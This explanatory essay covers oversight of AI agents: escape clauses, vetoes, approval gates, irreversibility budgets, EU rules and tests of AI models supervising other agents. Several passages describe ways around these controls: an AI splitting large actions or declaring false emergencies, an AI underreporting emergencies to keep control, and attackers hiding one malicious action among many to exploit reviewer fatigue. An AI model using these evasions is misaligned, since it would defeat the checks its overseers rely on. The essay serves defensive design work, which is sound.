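In the reservoir example with a bias of 0.1 and equally likely states, the best cap without audits is 0.90. Suppose the human audits every state above 0.90 and releases exactly the right amount there. The AI can then no longer pass off a lower state as one of these. The cap on unaudited releases only has to suit states up to 0.90, so the human can lower it to 0.80.

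An AI in state 0.85 would also have reason to request an audit, because it prefers releasing 0.85 to 0.80. Requests from states below the clause's trigger must therefore be refused. Halac and Yared point out that this requires no harsh punishment, since it is enough to give the agent the same action it would have received without asking. This is useful for an AI that nobody knows how to punish.

If auditing is worthwhile at all, Halac and Yared prove that a threshold with an escape clause is the best rule in any of these cases:

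- Audits are cheap enough.
- The agent always wants the highest action it can get.
- The principal can't commit to an action that looks wrong once the audit is complete.

They also prove that auditing every state is never best, however cheap audits are. The principal can save money by permitting a low action without an audit, since an agent that wants more has little reason to claim it needs less.

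The second case could describe an AI that developers reward simply for doing as much as possible. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) notes that giving an agent a permitted range reveals nothing about the state if the agent's preferences do not depend on it. Such an AI would release the maximum every day, so a cap alone would make no use of its knowledge. With an escape clause, the AI still asks for more every day, but the human learns from the audit when to agree.

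### When extreme states carry larger losses

An audit is worth more when errors in extreme states do more harm. Suppose errors in states above 0.90 count more heavily than the same errors elsewhere. The human can either use the best cap without audits or add the clause that requires audits in those states. With the clause, the expected loss is 0.0077 plus a tenth of the cost of an audit, however heavily those errors count, because audited releases are exactly right.

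| Weight on errors in states above 0.90 | Best cap without audits | Expected loss without audits | Highest cost per audit at which the clause is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.0087 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.0096 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.017 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.950 | 0.092 | 0.84 |

As the weight increases, the human can at first respond by raising the cap, so the value of an audit rises slowly. But no single cap suits every extreme state, and once the cap reaches about 0.95, a tenfold increase in the weight makes an audit roughly nine times as valuable. Each audit could be worth even more under a clause that required audits only in the very highest states.

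In the first row, where all errors count equally, auditing a slightly wider range of states is worth 0.01 per audit, the square of the bias, wherever the range begins. If an audit costs less than that, the human should lower the trigger until the AI has no discretion left, and if it costs more, the clause isn't worthwhile. When losses are heavier in the extremes, it makes sense to audit those states and leave the AI free in the others.

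### When audits cost more

Halac and Yared find that when audits cost more, the principal may do better to audit only intermediate states. Suppose all errors count equally and an audit costs 0.012. The cap of 0.90 alone gives an expected loss of 0.0087, and adding the clause that audits states above 0.90 raises it to 0.0089. A rule that audits only intermediate states lowers it to 0.0079. Under this rule, the AI may release anything up to 0.40, or between 0.80 and 0.90, without an audit. Any release between 0.40 and 0.80 requires an audit, which the human grants in states from 0.50 to 0.67.

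This rule works because an AI in a low state prefers to release less than 0.80. The gap stops it from exaggerating, so the human can keep the cap at 0.40 without auditing all states above 0.67.

However, the human has to make promises that few managers would keep. If an audit shows that the state is 0.65, the human must still allow a release of 0.70, because otherwise the AI would take 0.80 without asking for an audit. If an AI in state 0.45 asks for an audit, the human must refuse to release 0.45 even after learning that it is the right amount. Halac and Yared show that when the principal can't make such promises, the ordinary escape clause is again the best rule whenever auditing is worth its cost.

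Auditing only the middle of the range also leaves the largest releases unaudited. That would be a poor safeguard if those releases could destroy a town, though it may save money when all errors count equally.

If a human always grants requests that an audit supports, an AI that loses nothing by asking will ask too often. Halac and Yared suggest that the principal may then want the agent to give something up with each request. They assume that audits are perfectly accurate and expect their results to hold if audits are slightly inaccurate, but an audit that is often wrong uses resources without giving the principal much information.

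### What a veto does to ordinary proposals

An operator could instead let the AI propose every action and keep a right of veto. Dessein found that this usually lowers the principal's payoff unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Suppose a veto in the reservoir example means releasing 0.50. In state 0.55, the AI with a bias of 0.1 would like to propose 0.65. The operator would infer that the state is 0.55 and veto the proposal, because 0.50 is closer to the state. The AI expects this and proposes more than it wants, so its proposals, like its advice, become much less informative.

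*Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) restates Dessein's result for equally likely states. If a veto leads to a fixed release d, full delegation is better whenever the bias is at most (1 − d)/3. This limit is about 0.17 if a veto means releasing 0.50, and about 0.33 if it means releasing nothing. Above the limit, the veto is better if the principal is not too averse to risk. A steep loss can therefore be a reason not to use a veto, probably because the fixed release may be very far from what the state requires.

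Mylovanov shows that the result depends heavily on what happens after a veto. If a veto means releasing 0.90, the human has no reason to reject any lower proposal, because each one reveals a state that is at least as close to the proposal as to 0.90. The AI can then propose what it wants, and the outcome is the same as under the best cap. But a veto then causes the largest release the rule permits. People who want a veto over an irreversible action expect it to stop the action, so the default that keeps ordinary proposals informative may be the one they most want to avoid.

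Some vetoes improve the proposals an agent makes. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, finds that a veto is better than delegation, at any feasible level of conflict, if it makes the agent drop bad proposals and such proposals are likely enough. When bad proposals would cause catastrophic losses, they can be much rarer and the veto can still be better. In the reservoir example, an error that lost 1 was enough to cancel delegation's advantage over advice if it happened once in about 48 decisions. Suppose a veto destroys as much information as advice does but prevents every bad proposal, and each of those would lose 100. Then one bad proposal in about 4,800 decisions is enough to cancel delegation's advantage over the veto.

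How much choice an AI offers may depend on how likely it thinks a veto is. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer who does not know what the other side will accept. Suppose 0 means doing nothing, 1 is the action the AI wants most, and the human's ideal action is equally likely to be anywhere in between. If the AI's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and 1, its expected loss is 0.50 when it offers only 1, 0.41 when it offers the best single compromise, and 0.33 when it lets the human choose anything between 0 and 1. The risk of a veto is therefore a reason for the AI to offer the full range.

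Kartik and colleagues find that the proposer offers a narrower range of options when the two sides are more likely to agree, because a veto is less of a risk. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who approves nearly everything may see only the AI's preferred option.

Together, these models support a veto limited to a small class of potentially catastrophic actions. The AI can then use its information freely in ordinary decisions, and the human gives up some of that information only where a mistake would be very harmful.

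### Who decides that the situation is extreme

If only the AI can see whether the trigger has occurred, the clause depends on the AI's honesty. Suppose the AI may exceed a cap of 0.90 by declaring that the state is above 0.90, and nobody checks. If the AI has a bias of 0.1, its preferred release is above 0.90 whenever the state is above 0.80, so it declares an emergency in 20% of cases instead of 10%, and the cap has no effect.

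A clause that hands control to the human has the opposite weakness, because an AI that would rather keep control has a reason to report too few emergencies. Asking the AI to report its own uncertainty has the same weakness, and an overconfident AI would not recognize when to report, even if it wanted to.

A separate sensor can help if it does not share the AI's faults, as the satellites and radars helped the missile-warning officers. The operator can also tie the trigger to the proposed action instead of the state. A human who can't tell whether a flood is coming can still see that the AI wants to release more than 0.90, delete an archive or send a payment above a set amount. The AI might split a large action into many small ones, so the limit should also apply to the total over a day or a month.

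Governments have had to solve similar problems in their budget rules. Halac and Yared describe how Germany tightened the escape clause in its rule. Until 2010, the government could exceed the limit during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The newer clause applies to natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and greatly affect its finances. Parliament must approve each use and a plan to repay the extra debt.

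Much of this would suit an AI system. Requiring the emergency to be outside the agent's control stops the agent from gaining authority through a problem it created. For example, a coding agent that has filled a disk with its own files should not gain the right to delete someone else's. A body other than the agent decides whether the trigger has occurred. The repayment plan also makes the exception temporary, and an AI's emergency powers should expire unless someone renews them.

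### False triggers and missed triggers

A trigger that is too sensitive moves control when nothing is wrong, and one that is too strict leaves it in the wrong hands during an emergency. If a false trigger costs F and a missed one costs M, the clause should move control when the chance of a real emergency exceeds

F/(F + M).

The right setting depends on who gains control and on what happens if nobody acts:

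| What the clause does | Cost of a false trigger | Cost of a missed trigger | Move control when the chance of an emergency exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the AI wait for a human before deleting data | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Lets the AI delete data without a human | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| Lets the AI close a gas valve without a human | 10 | 100 | 9% |

The figures are invented, but they show why different clauses need different settings. A trigger that brings in a human can be sensitive, because a false alarm only causes a delay. A trigger that lets a machine do something irreversible should normally be much stricter. The gas valve is an exception because leaving it open may be worse than closing it unnecessarily.

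Sensitive triggers mostly produce false alarms. If a trigger fires at a 1% chance of an emergency, 99 of every 100 handovers are unnecessary, and the human may start approving whatever the AI proposes. If the human would then prevent only 20% of the harm, missing a trigger adds 20 units of harm instead of 100, and the best threshold rises from 1% to about 5%. An operator who adds more triggers should measure whether reviewers still catch harmful proposals.

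### Handing control to someone who has not been following

A human who suddenly takes over has to learn what is happening, what the AI has already done and which actions are still possible. Suppose this takes 20 minutes at the dam, and the water is rising 5 centimetres a minute and becomes dangerous at 2 metres. The trigger then has to fire at 1 metre. If the water reaches 1 metre ten times as often as it reaches 2 metres, nine in ten handovers turn out to be unnecessary.

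If the water rises by 20 centimetres a minute, it goes from zero to the dangerous level in only 10 minutes. No trigger based on the water level could then give the human enough time. The operator would need an earlier signal, such as a rainfall forecast, or a human who monitors events constantly. Otherwise the AI has to act under a rule that people approved in advance.

The clause also has to specify what happens while the human catches up. An AI planning to delete an archive can wait. At a dam, closing the gates might cause the disaster, so the AI could keep to the ordinary cap or follow a fixed schedule of releases. The clause should also make clear whose instructions count during the handover, which the rules left open for the Tupolev's crew at Überlingen.

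The handover has to include the original readings and a record of what the AI did before the trigger fired, because a human who sees only the AI's summary may repeat its mistake.

The human also gets little practice. If the trigger fires once every two years, the human makes only one such decision in that time, after a long period in which the AI handled everything else. The AI's record in those conditions is just as short, so the lack of practice does not by itself favour either of them. The operator can run exercises in which control moves without warning and compare how the human and the AI perform. If the human does badly even after training, a fixed emergency rule may be safer than a handover.

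## Approval requirements for irreversible actions by AI agents

An approval gate requires an AI agent to get a reviewer's decision before it takes certain actions. Like an escape clause, it transfers the right to decide when a condition is met, but the condition concerns the proposed action, such as whether anyone could undo it. Agents take too many steps for a person to approve them all, so the gate has to select the few that could do lasting harm, and the reviewer has to recognize which of those are mistakes.

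### How an approval gate works

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a gate that classifies each action by whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to free up space on a server. The gate then works roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes a command, and a separate program holds it before it runs.
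2. The program classifies the command by reversibility and impact.
3. It checks a list of forbidden actions, such as deleting anything from the customer database. A match blocks the command, whatever the other rules allow.
4. It checks a list of permitted actions, such as deleting temporary files. A match lets the command run without a prompt.
5. Anything left goes to a human, who approves or rejects it.

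The order matters because one command can match both lists. If it clears the temporary files and also deletes a customer table, the gate blocks it.

| | Small impact | Large impact |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Rename a draft: allow | Switch a website to a new version: allow if the old one is ready to restore, otherwise ask |
| Hard to undo | Delete a temporary file: allow | Delete the only copy of an archive: ask or block |

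In effect, the forbidden list limits what the AI may do, the permitted list covers the routine decisions delegated to it, and the AI only gives advice on everything else.

The operator has to decide how many actions should require human approval. Huang and Zhou point out that people who get too many prompts start to approve them by reflex, while too few prompts allow irreversible damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaves much of this choice to the user through five permission levels, which range from requiring approval for every dangerous action to requiring none at all.

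### Where classification fails

Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Suppose an agent turns off the nightly backups, then deletes the old backup copies, then reorganizes the live database. Each step looks safe by itself, because the backups can be turned back on, the old copies are unnecessary while the live database works, and a backup would normally protect against a mistake in the reorganization. But after the second step there is no backup, so a mistake in the third destroys the data for good. An approval gate that classified commands only by type would miss this. To catch it, the gate would have to check for a working backup just before the third step.

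*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, lists six ways in which humans can lose control. In one of them, an agent makes a series of minor tool calls, each authorized, that together have a result nobody can reverse.

Small losses of the same kind can also add up. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it also gave away a games console. An approval requirement that covered only large payments would not have stopped any of the discounts.

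Even for single actions, software has trouble separating the dangerous from the safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 possible actions by coding agents and deliberately included many hard cases. Some were disguised destructive commands, and others looked alarming but were harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. The approval gate used fixed rules to score the clear cases and a language model to give the rest a risk score from 0 to 100. To catch every action Turan labelled dangerous, the gate would have had to send almost every safe one to a human as well. A stronger model did only slightly better.

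People may not agree on what counts as dangerous. Turan had the same 125 actions labeled by three simulated reviewers, which were language models instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Human reviewers might agree more or less. But the simulated reviewers disagreed mainly about how much risk to tolerate. A better classifier can't settle that, so the organization that would bear the loss has to decide.

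### An irreversibility budget

Sahoo proposes an irreversibility budget to address harm that builds up over many steps. Each tool call gets a score between 0 and 1 for how irreversible it is, and the system keeps a running total. When the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent has to pause until a human authorizes it to continue. The agent must also present its planned calls and how much of the budget they would use.

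Groups of agents also have a shared budget. In Sahoo's illustrative scenario, eight surveillance drones each have a budget of 5 and share one of 25, so the shared limit stops the group once the drones have used a little over 3 each on average. If control weakens in other ways, such as when a drone only partly obeys a correction, the system freezes the budgets and permits only reversible actions. Sahoo did not test the budget on real or simulated agents.

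The same idea could limit an agent that issues refunds. Suppose each refund's score is its amount divided by $1,000, up to a maximum of 1, and the budget is 5. The agent can then pay out $5,000 in refunds of $1,000 or less before a human has to review them. Splitting a $900 refund into nine $100 refunds doesn't help the agent avoid review, because the total score is the same.

The budget can't replace a gate for single severe actions. Because no action scores more than 1, an agent with a budget of 5 could delete five irreplaceable archives before it had to pause. Sahoo's rule pauses the agent only after the total reaches the limit, so an agent at 4.9 could still take an action that scores 1. The operator could prevent this by adding each action's score to the total before the agent acts. Scoring actions by their expected irreversible loss in money, with no maximum, would let one severe action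 exceed the budget by itself.

Adding up scores also assumes that the harm from each action doesn't depend on the other actions. In the backup example, the three steps might score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The total of 0.5 is far below the limit, even though the steps together destroy the data. But an agent that sends 50 routine emails at 0.1 each has to stop. A budget is therefore better suited to repeated losses of one kind than to steps that are dangerous only in combination.

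### What current guidance and law require

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government safety institutes, took part in the consensus that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They accept that humans can't approve every action in a long chain, so they call for human decisions at defined points, which operators choose according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also say humans should be able to pause, stop and reverse an agent's actions through mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with. The consensus isn't legally binding. In its own, more specific framework for agents, the Singapore government asks organizations to require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user chooses.

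The proposal would also let operators relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is reasonable for frequent errors, but a good record is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophic errors, or about irreversible actions that the agent has not yet handled alone.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but Article 14, its main provision on human oversight, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. These general requirements let people intervene, but they don't require an agent to get approval before it takes an irreversible action.

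Being able to stop an agent does not help if a single command does all the damage before anyone can intervene. Gardhouse and colleagues note that operators can undo an agent's work only if there is a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

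Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap in the duties of deployers, the organizations that use these systems. Deployers must monitor a system, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend it if serious risks arise. But the Act doesn't clearly require them to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies, so a deployer might be free to leave off even a well-designed approval gate.

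Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on what people use it for, not on whether they can undo its actions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that screens job applications as high-risk, so Article 14 applies to it. For a coding agent with access to cloud infrastructure, the paper lists mainly transparency and cybersecurity rules. Article 14 might therefore not cover an agent that could wipe a company's servers.

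The high-risk obligations don't apply yet either. The EU has delayed them until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. According to Nannini and colleagues, the technical standard on human oversight was still a draft in early 2026, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

For now, approval requirements depend largely on developers' own rules. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, to require the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and to refuse some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent platform lets a person approve an action or change its details before it runs. Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a reviewer.

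Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that operators can reverse each group as a unit. This could remove the need for some approval prompts. For example, if a delete command moves files to a holding area for 30 days, operators can undo a mistaken deletion they notice within that time. Another option is a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach. Huang and Zhou cite OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that can run without any approval prompts because its sandbox limits the damage it can do.

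### Whether human approval works

The AI developers Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue, in which people stop reading approval prompts carefully, is a core vulnerability. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of AI agents also weakens the skills and attention that oversight requires.

One position paper points out that the person who approves an agent's actions is often the user who wants the task finished. This person has to follow plans, tool calls and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can review them. In research the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper presents no new data, and much of the research it draws on concerns automation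 or AI assistance in general. It gives good reasons to doubt that reviewers catch most harmful actions, but it doesn't estimate what share they catch.

In Anthropic's data on how people use its agents, experienced users let the agent act without approval prompts more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Interrupting can work well when an agent is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but it is little help against a deletion that takes less than a second.

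Turan simulated how reviewer fatigue could weaken an approval gate. In one version, the simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first 25 prompts. Its reliability then fell by two percentage points with each further prompt, until it reached 20%. When the gate sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% with the highest risk scores, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review.

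The same fatigue can be assumed in the running example, where an action has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. As before, the reviewer also blocks 5% of good actions, and the delay reduces the payoff by 1.

| Prompts in succession | Average catch rate | Expected value per action |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 8.0 |
| 50 | 87% | 7.4 |
| 100 | 56% | 5.8 |
| 200 | 38% | 4.9 |
| 500 | 27% | 4.4 |

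Letting the AI act alone is worth 4.5, so the gate is worse than no gate once the reviewer faces more than about 375 prompts. The exact number means little, because it depends on a fatigue curve that nobody has fitted to real reviewers. But for any reviewer who tires, extra prompts beyond some point lower the catch rate on the actions that matter.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a gate that required approval for 88% of routine actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When the gate required approval for only 26%, the chance stayed at zero until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions.

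### AI models as reviewers

An AI model that judges each action in a separate call does not tire as a person does. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested five models as supervisors of other AI agents in a simulated online shop. The agents had to pay compensation for late deliveries, recall products and record damaged stock. Their errors were all honest mistakes, such as overlooking a memo that changed the delivery dates.

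Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw everything the agent had done so far and what it was about to do. The irreversible actions were refunds, cancellations, emails, stock adjustments and declaring the task complete. The supervisor could let the action go ahead or, once per run, replace it with a different one.

Each supervisor watched 87 recorded runs, of which 62 had ended in failure and 25 in success, without knowing the outcomes. When a supervisor intervened, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to that moment and let the agent continue five times from the replacement action and five times from its original one. They measured the intervention's effect as the difference between the two success rates.

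| Supervisor | Failing runs in which it intervened | Gain in success rate on failing runs | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 |

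The supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run but repaired fewer than half. Some intervened when one correction could not save the run, or chose the wrong correction.

Four of the models also diagnosed the same failures afterwards, when they knew that the run had failed and could choose any step to correct. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at this, with a gain of 45.2 points, but it was the weakest live supervisor. The other three models showed no significant difference between the two tasks. A model that is good at explaining failures is therefore not necessarily good at preventing them, although only one of the four models showed a significant gap.

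GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early in a run. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read a document or look up an order instead of correcting the pending action. The agent still had to make the later decision by itself and could repeat its mistake. An operator choosing an AI supervisor should test it on live runs, because a good analysis of past incidents could lead the operator to choose the wrong model.

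DeepSeek produced 41 of the 62 failing runs as an agent, but as a supervisor it did about as well as any other model. So a model does not necessarily miss the kind of mistake it makes itself when it reviews work one action at a time.

### What the measured rates imply for a veto

A veto raises expected value if the losses it prevents are larger than the gains it blocks plus the losses caused by delay. We can apply this condition to the ReplayRCA results if we treat each run as a single proposal and assume that the operator halts the run whenever the supervisor intervenes.

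The catch rate then lies between two measured figures. The share of failing runs in which the supervisor intervened, 95% to 100%, is too high, because some interventions may have come after the damage was done. The share it repaired, 31% to 45%, is too low, because an agent that has been halted can't repeat its mistake. The false alarms give the false-block rate. With the gain, loss, failure rate and delay of the running example, the results are:

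| Supervisor | False-block rate | Catch rate needed | Possible catch rate | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8% | 35% | 45–95% | 5.0–7.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12% | 43% | 44–100% | 4.5–7.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 28% | 35–98% | 4.9–8.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32% | 81% | 33–100% | 2.1–5.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12% | 43% | 31–100% | 3.9–7.4 |

Without a supervisor, the expected value is 4.5. All five supervisors improve on this at the high end of the range. At the low end, only Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 clearly improve on it, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash roughly matches it and the other two do worse.

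The operator could instead let the agent continue after the correction, as in the test. False alarms did almost no harm there because the agents usually finished the task anyway. A supervisor would need to repair only 20% of failing runs to make up for the delay, and all five repaired more than that. For GPT-6 Luna, which raised the most false alarms, this arrangement gives an expected value of about 5.1 and avoids the risk of ending up with 2.1.

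The size of the loss matters more than the choice of supervisor. If a failure loses 1,000 instead of 100, none of the five supervisors needs a catch rate above about 8%, and all of them exceed that even on the low estimate. But if only one run in 1,000 fails, even a supervisor that caught every failure would save only 1 per run. The delay alone loses at least that much, and false blocks would lose another 0.4 even at the lowest rate in the test. The operator would then have to reserve the veto for unusually risky actions.

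Most alarms would also be false in ordinary use. In the test, 71% of runs failed, but if only 5% of an operator's runs failed, Gemini 3.8 Flash would raise about 48 correct alarms and 76 false ones per 1,000 runs. A human could check those 124 alarms far more easily than approve every irreversible action. Runs in the test averaged about 17 such actions, so 1,000 runs would produce about 17,000 approval prompts. The human would have to keep taking alarms seriously while knowing that most are false.

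These estimates are rough. One false alarm in 25 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, and at that rate Claude Haiku 5.5 would need a catch rate of 58% instead of 28%. All the runs came from one simulated shop, and the agents were small models. An agent trying to cause harm could disguise its actions or wait until the supervisor was likely to approve them, so an operator should not expect the same catch rates against it.
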